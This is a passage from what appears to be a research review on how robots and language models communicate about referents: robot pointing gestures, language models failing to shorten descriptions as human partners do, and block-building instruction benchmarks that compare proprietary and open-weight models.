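where ε is the smallest difference in distance that matters, about 10 cm in these animations. If one mug is 12 cm from the indicated point and another 18 cm, the limit is 22 cm and the gesture is ambiguous. If they are 4 cm and 20 cm away, the limit is 14 cm and only the nearer one qualifies. A single mug always qualifies, however far away it is. But when the robot points at a place on an empty table, the indicated point is itself a candidate, so θ is zero and the gesture has to be accurate to within about 10 cm.

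People's knowledge of the task also limits which places they think the robot could mean. When the robot pointed at the edge of a stack of blocks, where a new block would fall off, 9 of 30 people accepted the edge as the intended place, while 26 accepted the top of the stack. When people were told that there was no gravity, 24 accepted the edge and 12 accepted the top.

The rule suggests that a marked grid makes pointing at a place easier to understand, because it reduces the candidates to a few squares. But if 10 cm really is the threshold, neighbouring squares only a few centimetres apart would still be ambiguous, and the robot would have to add words. The words used in the experiment, "that" and "there", couldn't help because they fit every candidate, and removing them made no difference to people's judgements. The researchers also scripted the gestures, so these results don't show how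 a robot should choose between pointing and describing.

Animations may make robots seem easier to understand than they are. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) compared an online survey with a real-world experiment on robots that communicate through several channels. Average scores for understanding what the robot had communicated were 0.65 online and 0.35 in the real world. The drop might be smaller for pointing, because a real arm gives people depth cues that a flat picture lacks.

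### Saying less to a familiar partner

People shorten their descriptions as they learn what their partner understands. Language models usually don't do this by default. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) compared people with models that accept images as well as text. Over four rounds of describing baskets, pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% while using fewer words. Pairs of models stayed at around 450 words. They reused at least 60% of their earlier wording, which in people would suggest that the partners had agreed on a name, but the models were mostly repeating the same long description.

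Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found the same failure in every language model they tested that had not been specially trained. Additional training made the models' messages shorter and more stable over repeated exchanges, but people still improved more, shortening their messages to an average of 17.3 characters.

Models can also shorten their messages when told to. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) found that they do so when forcefully told to use few words, but not when asked to be concise yet informative. This difference explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether models can shorten their messages. In one of those studies, pairs of models told to shorten their descriptions did so without losing accuracy.

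In RSA terms, the forceful prompt increases the penalty for using more words. This penalty alone can shorten messages, so short messages don't show that the model has learned anything about its partner. In the account by Hawkins and colleagues, speakers use fewer words because they have become surer of what the listener will understand, and they lengthen their descriptions again for a stranger. Following a word limit would not lead a model to do the same.

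Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models on simulated reference games, without any further data from people. When the trained models described photographs and abstract figures to human listeners, their messages became up to 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by 15% and the listeners responded faster. Training on success alone or cost alone didn't work, as one would expect from the speaker's utility. A speaker has to care about cost to drop words that do no harm, and about success to keep the words that the listener needs.

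Another option is to store the agreed names outside the model. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a system that keeps separate lists of the names that partners have agreed on, are still negotiating or have ruled out. So far the system only interprets recorded descriptions, but a machine speaker could use the same lists to check whether a short name is safe to use.

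### Instructing a builder

Block building is harder for language models than a reference game because each instruction has to fit what is already on the board. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests 15 models as instructors on 20 target structures, with 20 turns each. Three copies of a model each see one side of the target and write instructions for a builder, which sees only the board and their messages. The builder is always GPT-4o-mini, and it chooses from a short list of moves that would bring the structure closer to the target.

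| | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the blocks | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Quality of individual messages | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Progress on the structure | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The proprietary models wrote better messages by these scores but made less progress. Nath and colleagues attribute this to instructions to remove blocks. Models that made more use of what only they could see gave more corrections, and three instructors giving different corrections could keep the builder undoing its work. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only 15 models.

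The message scores also came from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether a message was new and used the instructor's own view, not whether the builder would understand it. In an RSA model, the value of a message depends on its effect on the listener. A separate score for whether the instructors' messages together gave the builder enough information did distinguish successful turns from unsuccessful ones. Several of the models are now well behind the best available, so their ranking matters less than the gap between writing a good message and getting the right block placed.

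In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) used the same task to measure how much progress models lose when they have to communicate. The researchers started most of the structures partly built and counted the percentage points of completion that GPT-4.1-mini added.

| Arrangement | Points added |
|---|---|
| One builder that sees all three sides | 62.4 |
| Instructors and builder, all of whom see all three sides | 10.1 |
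| Instructors who each see one side, and a builder who sees none | 5.8 |

Most of the loss occurs as soon as the builder has to work from other models' instructions, even though it can see the whole target. But the lone builder received a list of correct moves, while the builder in the other two arrangements had only a tool for checking the instructors' suggestions. The comparison therefore exaggerates the loss caused by communicating.

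VanderHoeven and colleagues also told the builder to interpret messages pragmatically, by considering how well they followed Grice's maxims. This raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini gave the instructions (p ≈ .05), but only from 7.9 to 8.4 when the newer GPT-5.4-mini did (p = .74). The researchers think the newer model may already write instructions that a literal listener can follow. That would fit RSA, in which a good speaker leaves the listener less to infer, but one borderline result among several comparisons is weak evidence for their explanation.
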